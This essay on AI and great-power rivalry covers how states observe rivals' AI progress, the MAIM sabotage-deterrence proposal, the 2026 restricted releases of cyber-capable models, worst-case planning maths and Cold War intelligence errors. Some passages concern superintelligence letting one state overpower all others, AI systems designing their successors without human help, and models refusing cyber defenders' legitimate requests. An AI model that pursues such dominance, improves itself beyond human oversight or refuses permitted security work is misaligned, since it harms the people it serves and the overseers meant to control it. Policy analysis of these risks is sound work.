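A country that wants to be first probably needs buildings that satellites can easily spot, while a country content to be six months behind may not. The follower's advantage depends on having a leader to learn from, so it would shrink if the leader's models became harder to observe, and a follower could not count on it for a real breakthrough of its own.

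### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most prominent proposal that depends on watching a rival comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overpower all others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. In its account, major powers would sabotage any such project, at first with cyber attacks and possibly with missiles, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation,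 MAIM relies on the threat of striking first, so a state has to know when its rival is getting close to superintelligence.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that it would know. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out his four objections:

1. Chips, compute and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a new algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data may matter just as much. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
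2. Progress may come in bursts that are too quick for spies to report and governments to act on.
3. Development takes place in many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites. He counts at least a dozen in the United States alone, and thinks China has the easier job, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese ones are hard to infiltrate. The AI tools that might one day verify scattered projects don't exist yet.
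4. Spying can itself start a crisis. A state cannot easily distinguish a spy who is checking on its progress from one who is stealing the research, and it has a reason to spread false information that makes its programme look weaker.

Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI programme. It could see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what turned out to be a national cloud computing service, or it could overlook a powerful new model design and find that its rival had already won. He thinks the fear of missing something would push both sides towards attacking early, since each would know the other was considering it too.

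Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is close to superintelligence. Its intelligence service raises the alarm 90 percent of the time when the rival is close, and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32 percent. If the government believes that an attack would work, and that failing to attack a rival that is close would be nine times as bad as attacking one that isn't, it should attack whenever the chance is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. It would therefore attack after every alarm, even though about two in three are false. If the service cut its false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, about five alarms in six would be real.

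Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict. They reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because states will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone proposes. MAIM is meant to make this safer by adding agreed warnings, gradual steps of escalation and, eventually, inspections of data centres. They also reject the idea that progress would be too fast to follow, since most projections give a rival months or years to react after AI research becomes fully automatic. (AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's critique, belongs to Hendrycks's own organisation, and he edits it.)

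The reply is right that abandoning MAIM would not make anything easier to see, but it doesn't fully meet Arnold's point, because mistakes do more harm under a policy of sabotage than under one of watching and catching up. Gradual escalation only partly helps, because minor sabotage does less harm when it is a mistake but is therefore tempting to use more often. If a missed warning did 99 times as much harm as a mistaken piece of minor sabotage, the threshold in the example would fall to 1 percent, and the government would interfere before any alarm had gone off.

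Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human help as clear grounds for disruption. This warning sign is one of the hardest to observe, because from outside it would look like any other use of the same chips. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models, and a foreign intelligence service would have far less information. It might learn more from what the companies announce, since several have openly described their plans to automate AI research.

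### What can be seen, inferred or hidden

| | What belongs here | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see | Large data centres and their power supply; sales of foreign-made chips; what open-weight models can do, and much of what closed ones on sale can do | Dates and buildings say little about what comes next |
| Outsiders can infer | A country's total compute; the size of large training runs; the gap between released models | Smuggled and rented chips; the choice of test; the definition of a gap |
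| Rivals can usually hide | Unreleased models; new training methods; small training runs; who is using a data centre and for what; how far AI research has become automatic | Only spies, leaks, inspections or the developer's own statements help |

Companies can change how much access outsiders have to their models whenever they like. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a service it runs itself, so foreign testers can prompt it but cannot retrain it to see what else it might do.

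## Can offensive AI be told apart from defensive AI?

A government that knew exactly how capable a rival's model was would still have to judge what the rival wanted it for. That judgment is easier when weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. Jervis described four possible worlds, based on whether the two kinds of weapon can be told apart and whether attack or defence has the advantage.

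| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays | A security dilemma, but rivals can often be secure at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may be easy | Doubly stable |

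If attack has the advantage and offensive arms look like defensive ones, a state that wants only security cannot get it without frightening its neighbours. If defence has the advantage, new weapons add more to their owner's security than they take from anyone else's, so a state can respond slowly to a neighbour's new weapons even when it cannot tell what they are for. Jervis thought most of history looked like this. Where offensive and defensive arms look different, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy, and can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. If attack has the advantage, they still have to watch one another closely, and a very frightened state might strike first anyway.

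Jervis uses Europe before 1914 as an example of both the most dangerous world and the safest. Governments believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, so they raced to arm and mobilise. In his view, the weapons of the time favoured defence, and Germany and France could both have made themselves secure behind strong frontiers. The danger came largely from this misjudgement, and governments could misjudge AI in the same way.

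He also offers some tests for sorting weapons. A fort is defensive because it cannot move into anyone else's territory. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Many others can be either, depending on the circumstances, such as the anti-aircraft missiles that covered Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. The mobility test is little help with AI, because software has no range and can run wherever there is a computer. The surprise test is more useful, at least for attacks on computers.

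### Military or civilian?

It makes little sense to ask whether a warehouse of chips is offensive or defensive, so Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe start by asking how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. In a 2023 article, they judged this by four things: what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to identify as military by all four measures, while a small military drone is hard to tell from a civilian one.

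The other dimension is integration, meaning how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. It matters because inspecting a widely used technology might also reveal information about other products. An inspector in a drone factory might find out about dozens of military and commercial products, while one in a nuclear power station finds out almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

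Vaynman and Volpe applied the two dimensions to 24 weapon technologies, mostly from the past 150 years. Some technologies changed category as they developed, which brought the total to 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970 | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 |

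They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" for arms control. For technologies there, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating but cannot accept them because the inspectors would see too much. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology is covered by an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Space technology shows how peaceful uses and weapons can become hard to tell apart. In the 1960s, American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

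Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too, but their data do not establish this. They counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out technologies that improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and most uses of AI. They say that most of the technologies they left out would also have been hard to tell apart and widely used, and that no treaty limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the lack of treaties is weak evidence. Five cases is also a small number, and motor vehicles are an odd one to include, since few governments have ever tried to limit trucks. Putting AI in the dead zone is a reasonable inference from what AI is like, but it may hold for only some uses.

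### From the chip to the weapon

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) asks how well an outsider could tell military from civilian purposes at each stage of an AI system's development. He wrote the paper while working at OpenAI.

Hickey rates the distinguishability of computing power as low to medium. The same chips can run a climate model or a simulation for military planners. Equipment used in the field offers some clues, because it needs to be tough and secure more than fast, and armies mostly use older types of chip for it. But a military that wants to analyse satellite photographs or design weapons can use the same chips as a bank.

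A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield, and long-term planning is useful to both generals and retailers. Hickey expects the line between civilian and military AI to fade as models become more general, which is their developers' goal. He contrasts general models with self-driving car systems, whose narrow knowledge limits the harm they can do.

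The data used to fine-tune a model are much better evidence of the developer's purposes than the mass of text used for its original training. Someone who fine-tunes a model on radar and satellite images of missile launchers probably wants to find missile launchers. But outsiders rarely see those data. A developer can also cheaply convert a civilian model to military use by fine-tuning it. Sometimes new instructions are enough, and then there are no fine-tuning data to examine.

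Hickey thinks it is relatively easy to tell whether fielded military hardware is offensive or defensive. He writes that Vladimir Putin supported a 2009 deployment of Aegis, the American ship-based missile defence system, because it would have done little against Russia's missiles, and that this let Washington show it was worried about Iran. But hardware can be ambiguous too. When the United States later built a land-based version of Aegis in Romania, Moscow complained that the launchers could also fire cruise missiles at Russia.

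AI may also remove some of the features that make hardware recognisable. In their chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe describe a self-steering cargo ship with hidden missile launchers. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it can look much more like a merchant ship. They think software could turn some civilian systems into military ones within hours, a change that once took months.

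Hickey adds that the stages at which purposes are hardest to identify are also the least threatening, since nobody can attack a neighbour with a stock of chips. This is reassuring only if moving from one stage to the next takes a long time. If a country needs three years to build missiles, its neighbours have three years of warning however good its models are, but they have almost none if it only needs to give a model new instructions.

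Hickey suggests measuring how much civilian AI progress carries over to the military as a ratio, y/x, where civilian AI improves by x percent and military ability improves by y percent as a result. If a new model is 20 percent better at office work and makes an air force 2 percent more effective, the ratio is 0.1, and a rival can mostly ignore the release. If the air force became 18 percent more effective, the ratio would be 0.9, and the rival would have to treat each commercial release as a military one. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low because models were too unreliable for most military work. It is probably much closer to 1 in cyber operations, because attackers and defenders begin with the same task.

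### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a model reads the code of a program used worldwide and finds a place where the program accepts more data than it has room for. To check whether the flaw matters, the model writes a file that exploits it to take control of the program. A defender needs this test because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. An attacker needs the same file as the beginning of a weapon, so up to this point both have done the same work with the same model.

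A defender who finds a flaw reports it so that the program's maker can repair it, while an attacker keeps it secret. By Jervis's test, a hidden flaw is an offensive weapon, since it depends on surprise and is nearly worthless once the other side has repaired it. A government might keep a flaw only for spying, but that can look much like an attack to the victim. Although the two purposes are distinct, outsiders see only the flaws that are reported. If a state finds 1,000 flaws, publishes 900 and keeps 100, its rival sees exactly what it would see if the state had found 900 and published them all.

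Whether such models favour attack depends mostly on how fast people install repairs. Suppose a network has 20 serious flaws that a good model could find, and an attacker needs only one. If each flaw has a 95 percent chance of having been repaired, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. At 99 percent it falls to 18 percent, and at 99.9 percent to 2 percent. Better models on both sides could therefore help either the attacker or the defender. A country with well-run networks and one that takes months to install repairs would be in different columns of Jervis's table, even if they had the same model.

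Even fixing a flaw in a program can temporarily help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find it. Anyone who has not yet installed the new version is then in more danger than before.

### Restricted access in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this problem in 2026, and both tried to solve it by limiting who could use their models. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), the model had found flaws in every browser and operating system, and Anthropic argued that attackers could exploit a broad release.

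Anthropic instead gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, to give defenders "a head start". It names eleven other partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says it extended access to more than 40 further organisations. According to TechInformed, the members would use the model partly for plainly protective work, such as securing the devices on a company's network. They would also use it to do what attackers do, but with the owner's permission. This includes searching finished programs for flaws without seeing their source code, and penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to test its security.

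Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused many defenders' requests. These refusals reflect how hard it is for developers, too, to tell offensive use from defensive use, since a request from a defender may read exactly like one from a criminal. OpenAI therefore checks who is asking. In August it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 that is more willing to help with security work than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

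OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber attack. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included organisations that protect critical infrastructure and the US government, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

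A foreign government could reasonably read these decisions as defensive. Many Glasswing partners make software that the rest of the world uses, so a repair to Linux protects servers in Shanghai as well as in Chicago. Keeping the model from the public also keeps it from criminals, who threaten every country. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned with the whole industry.

A suspicious official in Beijing would also notice that all eleven named Glasswing partners are based in the United States. The American government, which both defends and attacks networks, had the full version of Astra, and outsiders could not see which agencies used it or for what. OpenAI's plan for cybersecurity, signed by Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, says that wider access to such tools can help protect "our national security". None of this shows that Washington meant to attack anyone,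 but a government that wanted exclusive use of an offensive tool would also have kept it from the public and from foreigners.

An observer can learn from an action whether a government is defensive or aggressive only if the two kinds would act differently. Suppose the official starts by thinking there is an even chance that the Americans want the model mainly for defence. If a defensive government and an aggressive one would each restrict it 95 percent of the time, the restriction leaves the chance at 50 percent. Published repairs are better evidence, because a government that planned to use the flaws would be destroying its own weapons. If a defensive government had a 90 percent chance of publishing repairs for most of the flaws it found, and an aggressive one only a 30 percent chance, seeing the repairs would raise the chance to 75 percent, though the official would still wonder about unpublished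 flaws.

The restrictions also lose much of their effect over time. AISI estimated that open-weight models were only months behind on cyber tasks, so defenders had only that long to make repairs before anyone could download a model of similar ability. This head start makes most sense for defence, but it also puts pressure on attackers to act early, because a flaw is most useful to them before other people's models find it.

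### Is AI different from other weapons?

Keir Lieber and John Mearsheimer have argued that most weapons serve both attack and defence. Mearsheimer starts from the assumption that every great power has some ability to attack. Lieber, who studied railways, artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, doubts that the offence-defence balance explains much about war and peace. If they are right, governments have never been able to infer a rival's purposes from its weapons, and AI has not changed that.

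Jervis reports similar complaints from the disarmament talks between the world wars. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons could clearly fall on one side or the other even without an exact line between them. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack, but the conference never produced a treaty.

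The objection is strong against the idea that AI has blurred a clear line between attack and defence, but much weaker against Vaynman and Volpe's question about military and civilian uses. In 18 of their 29 cases, observers could tell the two uses apart fairly easily. A tank can defend or attack, but it is clearly military, and a neighbour who counts 500 tanks knows roughly how large an armoured attack could be. A neighbour who counts 500,000 chips doesn't know how many of them will ever do anything military. AI is unusual because outsiders have trouble telling both attack from defence and military from civilian use, at least until someone puts it into a recognisable weapon. Cyber weapons and some biotechnology have the same problem.

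### Drawing the line on purpose

Vaynman and Volpe think the line could become clearer, as it did between Soviet missiles and space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Americans demanded inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart, because missiles stood in underground silos at remote sites, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The SALT agreement followed in 1972 without inspections.

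Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the rockets. The two governments were not trying to reassure each other when they put missiles underground to protect them from attack and built bigger space rockets to lift heavier loads.

Their 2025 chapter proposes that the leading AI states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI systems recognisable. Its members could require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or isolated networks, or show its reasoning in a form people can check. Companies that complied could win government contracts, and countries outside the cartel would have to follow its rules to buy the technology. The proposal is partly modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell nuclear equipment only to countries that accept safeguards.

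The weakness of a watermark is that it is there only if someone agrees to add it, whereas missile silos were visible because each side wanted silos anyway. A watermark would show that a marked system was military, but not that an unmarked one was civilian, so a state could cheat by leaving it out. Checking for cheating would require the inspections that states in the dead zone refuse. Separate networks are more promising, since armed forces already want them for secrecy. In 2024, for example, Anthropic put Claude on a Top Secret network so that the US nuclear weapons agency could test it. But a classified network is no easier for a rival to see into, and the public could use the same model.

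Limits might work better on weapons that contain AI than on general models, which Hickey concludes would be harder to restrict. He points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side was confident that it could recognise the other's missiles. Limits on weapons would do nothing about cyber attacks, where there may be no hardware to recognise.

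Vaynman and Volpe (2023) suggest that states in the dead zone might do better to make rules about behaviour, such as which targets a state may attack, than about who may have a technology. Observers would need to see only what a rival did, but Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done.

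## Does uncertainty about a rival lead governments to plan for the worst?

A government that does not know how strong its rival is still has to decide how much to build. People who worry about AI's opacity expect such a government to prepare for the upper end of the estimates. Panic can lead to that choice, but so can calmly weighing the risks of building too little against those of building too much.

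### A planning rule

Suppose a government must choose how large a rival force to prepare for. If the rival turns out to be stronger than the plan, each unit of shortfall costs u, mostly in lost security. If the rival turns out to be weaker, each unit of surplus costs o, mostly in wasted money. Let F be the chance that the rival's force is no larger than the plan. Preparing for one more unit wastes o with probability F and saves u with probability 1 − F. It is worth doing as long as u(1 − F) is greater than oF, so the best plan is the one at which

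F = u / (u + o)

A newsagent deciding how many papers to order faces the same sum, and textbooks on stock control call it the newsvendor problem.

With u = 9 and o = 1, F is 0.9, so the government should prepare for a force that it thinks the rival has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If the forecast follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, that force is m + 1.28s. A government whose best guess is 200 enemy missiles, with a standard deviation of 50, should prepare for 264. If it then loses a good spy and the standard deviation doubles to 100, it should prepare for 328, even though the rival has built nothing new and the best guess is still 200.

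When a surplus is worse than a shortfall, greater uncertainty lowers the best plan. With u = 1 and o = 9, the best plan is m − 1.28s, or 136 missiles at the narrower spread and 72 at the wider one. If the two are equally bad, the government should prepare for its best guess, however unsure it is. Uncertainty therefore raises plans only for a government that fears a shortfall more than a surplus, as most defence ministries do. A government might not if it could catch up quickly after a late start, or if it thought arming would provoke the war it wanted to avoid.

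American analysts in the early Cold War reasoned in much the same way, without the algebra. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the CIA's estimates, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that they believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". He thinks they overlooked the possibility that Soviet leaders might have been building partly in response to American forces. In that case, a surplus does harm beyond the money spent on it, because it can enlarge the threat. If allowing for this raised o from 1 to 3, F would fall to 0.75 and the plan would fall from 264 missiles to 234.

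Garthoff also notes that nobody directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That was a choice for policymakers, but analysts sometimes made it for them by hedging their estimates. A country can then add a safety margin twice. If the evidence points to 200 missiles, but analysts report 264 as their best guess and planners who don't know this includes a margin add another 64, the country prepares for 328.

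The same arithmetic applies to AI. The hypothetical analyst guessing a rival model's time horizon a year after its release had a middle estimate of 10.6 hours and a range of about 3 to 38 hours. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the true horizon is above that range, a government with u = 9 and o = 1 would prepare for a 38-hour model.

### Two states that follow the rule

Now suppose that two similar states apply the rule to each other. Each one's best guess of the other's force is correct, but each has a spread of s around it, and each builds b times its planning figure. If x is the force that both have once they stop building, then

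x = b(x + 1.28s), which gives x = 1.28s × b / (1 − b)

With b = 0.8 and s = 50, two states that start with no missiles build arsenals of 51 each, which grow to 92, then 125, and approach 256. Doubling the spread, s, doubles the level they approach.

| Share of the planning figure that each state builds (b) | Final force, s = 50 | Final force, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 512 |
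| 0.9 | 576 | 1,152 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

All the arms in this example come from uncertainty. If each state knew exactly what the other had, s would be zero, and with b below 1 both would gradually disarm. If the states differ, with one building b₁ times its planning figure and the other b₂ times, their arms still settle as long as b₁ × b₂ is below 1. One state can therefore build twice its planning figure without starting an endless race, provided the other builds less than half of its own.

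This illustration does not model any real arms race, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. For example, it holds the spread constant as forces grow. If the spread were instead a quarter of the rival's force, each state would build 0.8 × (1 + 1.28 × 0.25), or 1.06 times what its rival had, and the race would never end even though b is below 1. With a spread of only a tenth, the multiplier would be 0.90 and both forces would shrink. Enough uncertainty on both sides could therefore turn a rivalry that would otherwise die down into a race.

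The illustration also assumes that b stays the same however expensive the race becomes. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter ridicules this assumption in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He describes a 1958 study that supposed the Soviet Union would need at least 50,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, which might drive the West to build half a million missiles in reply. He points out that these would have cost more, at the going price, than the American economy produced in a year, and that a government would have stopped long before. He adds that a very large threat can discourage a response. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, argued against a large missile defence partly because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it.

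Finally, each state in the example cares only about how many weapons the other has. Real governments also consider whose weapons they are, and the United States does not build missiles to match Britain's or France's.

### Caution and threat inflation

The rule that governments plan for the worst describes an honest government that wants to be safe. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, and many people can gain from it. An air force may want more bombers, a candidate may want a campaign issue, and an arms company may want orders.

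Honest caution and threat inflation can look the same from outside because both can produce the same high estimate of a rival's capability. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, who studied the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, suggested some ways to tell them apart. People who inflate a threat make claims that disinterested experts find implausible. They choose the worst answer to every question, even when the questions are largely unrelated, and they demand more proof of reassuring evidence than of alarming evidence. They may also argue in a circle, citing the rival's hostility as proof of its weapons and the weapons as proof of its hostility.

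Estimates can also run high because analysts work from what a rival's factories could produce. They may do this in good faith, since factories may be the best evidence available when nobody can see the rival's plans. But the rival may build much less than its factories allow.

### The naval scare of 1909

Before the First World War, the British public expected the navy to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two naval powers combined. The Admiralty had assumed that Germany would have no more than 13 by the spring of 1912, but in early 1909 it warned that Germany would probably have 17 by then and could have 21, while Britain would have only 18. Germany had ten in the spring of 1912.

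Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, uses the navy's records to trace how it estimated German shipbuilding capacity. From 1905, British naval attachés in Berlin toured the German shipyards and reported that they could build far more than they were building. A battleship's heavy guns and their mountings took the longest to make. Most of these came from Krupp's works at Essen, and visitors could see that Krupp was expanding fast. In 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Edmond Slade, concluded that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty put the British maximum at six.

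This caused little alarm until the autumn, when the attaché reported that the German navy had promised contracts for some of the next year's ships about six months early. Sir Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers, went to look. The Schichau yard at Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw workers laying the keel of a battleship that the navy was not due to order until April.

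The Admiralty was right about the early contracts, as Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted in March 1909. But he insisted, truthfully, that the ships would not be ready any sooner. German yards took 36 to 40 months to finish a large warship, partly because the navy kept changing designs and partly because the two firms that made nearly all the armour were usually late. British visitors had admired the factories without learning about the delays.

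Seligmann finds that the Admiralty consistently gave its information "the worst possible interpretation", but he doesn't think it was inventing a threat. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge, had a reputation for cutting defence spending, and he risked his career to demand more ships. The navy was still repeating the claim about early contracts in internal papers in 1913, when it no longer had any political use. The navy was wary of H. H. Mulliner, an arms manufacturer who had sent it alarming news about Krupp, because he stood to profit. It was less wary of Dawson, although Vickers stood to profit too.

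The planning rule helps to explain why the Admiralty chose the high figure. Britain had always been able to build ships faster than anyone else, so it could wait to see what a rival did. Any shortfall would be temporary, and u was low. Once the Admiralty believed that Germany could build as fast as Britain, it could no longer rely on catching up. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was not what the Germans said they would do but "what they can do when the need arises".

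In 1909 Britain ordered eight large warships instead of the four that cabinet members trying to limit spending wanted. Winston Churchill, who had been one of them, later conceded that they had been right about the number of German ships but wrong to resist the extra British ones, given the war that followed. Governments don't always regret overestimating a rival, partly because the overestimate can turn out to be useful.

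### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 700 to 800 heavy bombers within a few years. According to Garthoff, it never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as refueling tankers. The estimators knew little about current production and assumed that the Soviet air force wanted what the American one would have wanted in its place. Public alarm about a "bomber gap" lasted until about 1958, when CIA analysts used photographs from U-2 spy planes to work out what Soviet aircraft factories were producing and lowered the estimates.

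Fears of a "missile gap" followed. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. By 1960 they had lowered their forecasts but disagreed widely. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the competing figures for missiles ready on their launchers. The table compares these with the agencies' estimate after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union.

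| Estimate | Made in | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| All agencies except the Air Force | September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, dissenting | September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Later finding | | 4 | 105–120 (October) |

Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful of their bulky first missile and wait for a better one. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that U.S. intelligence agencies understood this by September 1961. Their new forecast for 1963 was close to the actual number.

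The Air Force gave the highest forecasts and had the most to gain, since it would own most of the American missiles. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower figures. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, names the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, as the worst offender in using the scare to enlarge the budget. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Garthoff says that the State Department's intelligence office, which had no missiles to buy, gave forecasts nearly as high as the Air Force's.

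The Air Force's handling of the evidence looks more like threat inflation. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing its long-range missile for many months. The CIA, the Army and the Navy took this as a sign that the missile had problems. The Air Force argued that the missile had no problems and that the Russians were already deploying it. It is hard to see what evidence could count against a missile being ready if a pause in testing counts in favor.

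Party politics helped sustain belief in a missile gap. John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 election, although the CIA's director had told him in July of the conflicting estimates, according to Military Wiki. Historians still disagree about whether he believed his claims. President Eisenhower had reassuring evidence from the U-2 but kept it secret, so the public had to take his word for it.

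The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged Americans to believe that he had more long-range missiles than he did. This is the kind of misrepresentation that James Fearon expects between rivals. But Khrushchev told the truth in January 1960 when he announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The American estimate at the time was 700,000 higher. When the CIA made the services justify their figures in detail, they often could not, and the agencies accepted that his number was "substantially correct".

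Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because they could search more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 could. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), Stoertz, an American intelligence officer, explains that the U-2 could not cover enough of the country to establish the size of its missile force. By September 1961, the agencies still claimed good satellite coverage of only just over half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, but that was enough to change most minds, though not the Air Force's.

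In the 1950s, American intelligence agencies overestimated some Soviet forces and underestimated others. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 launchers for the shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe, but it deployed 709. They forecast 700 medium bombers when there would be more than twice as many. In the early 1950s, they underestimated Soviet military manpower by at least a million and a half. Garthoff attributes the errors about missiles and bombers largely to "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. The Americans cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, so they expected too many of those and too few of the others. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) blames a similar habit for forecasts that the Soviet Union would build 500 missiles a year, which estimators had based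 on what American industry could produce.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s analysts could count Soviet silos well from satellite photographs, but Americans still argued about what the missiles were for. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the official estimates were too low. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let three groups of outside experts examine the same secret evidence. Two groups studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. People usually mean this third group when they refer to "Team B".

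Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the team's task as determining whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates held. Nobody asked a third team whether Soviet aims were less ambitious. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's review, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), supports outside criticism in principle but finds that the choice of members for Pipes's Team B decided the outcome in advance. It also credits the team with some valid technical criticisms and declines to judge which side was right. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to produce a bleaker estimate. He valued worst-case analysis but thought the main estimate should describe what was likely to happen.

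Pipes defended the group in *Team B*. He objected to the American belief that nuclear weapons could serve only to deter, and thought the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders shared it. So he too accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, but he thought it had made them too complacent.

Team B's forecasts were inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The Soviet Union eventually built almost 500, according to The Space Review. Team B also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing. An analyst who reasons this way becomes more alarmed as he finds less evidence. *Team B*, an encyclopedia article on the episode, quotes Garthoff's later verdict that virtually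 all the group's criticisms "proved to be wrong".

Other forecasts of the time were just as far off. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the physicist Pavel Podvig, cites intelligence projections that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had about 2,200, the same as the United States, and was adding about 500 a year. At that pace it would have had about 7,200 ten years later, and the real figure was about 6,400. The higher projection assumed that the Soviet Union would more than double its rate.

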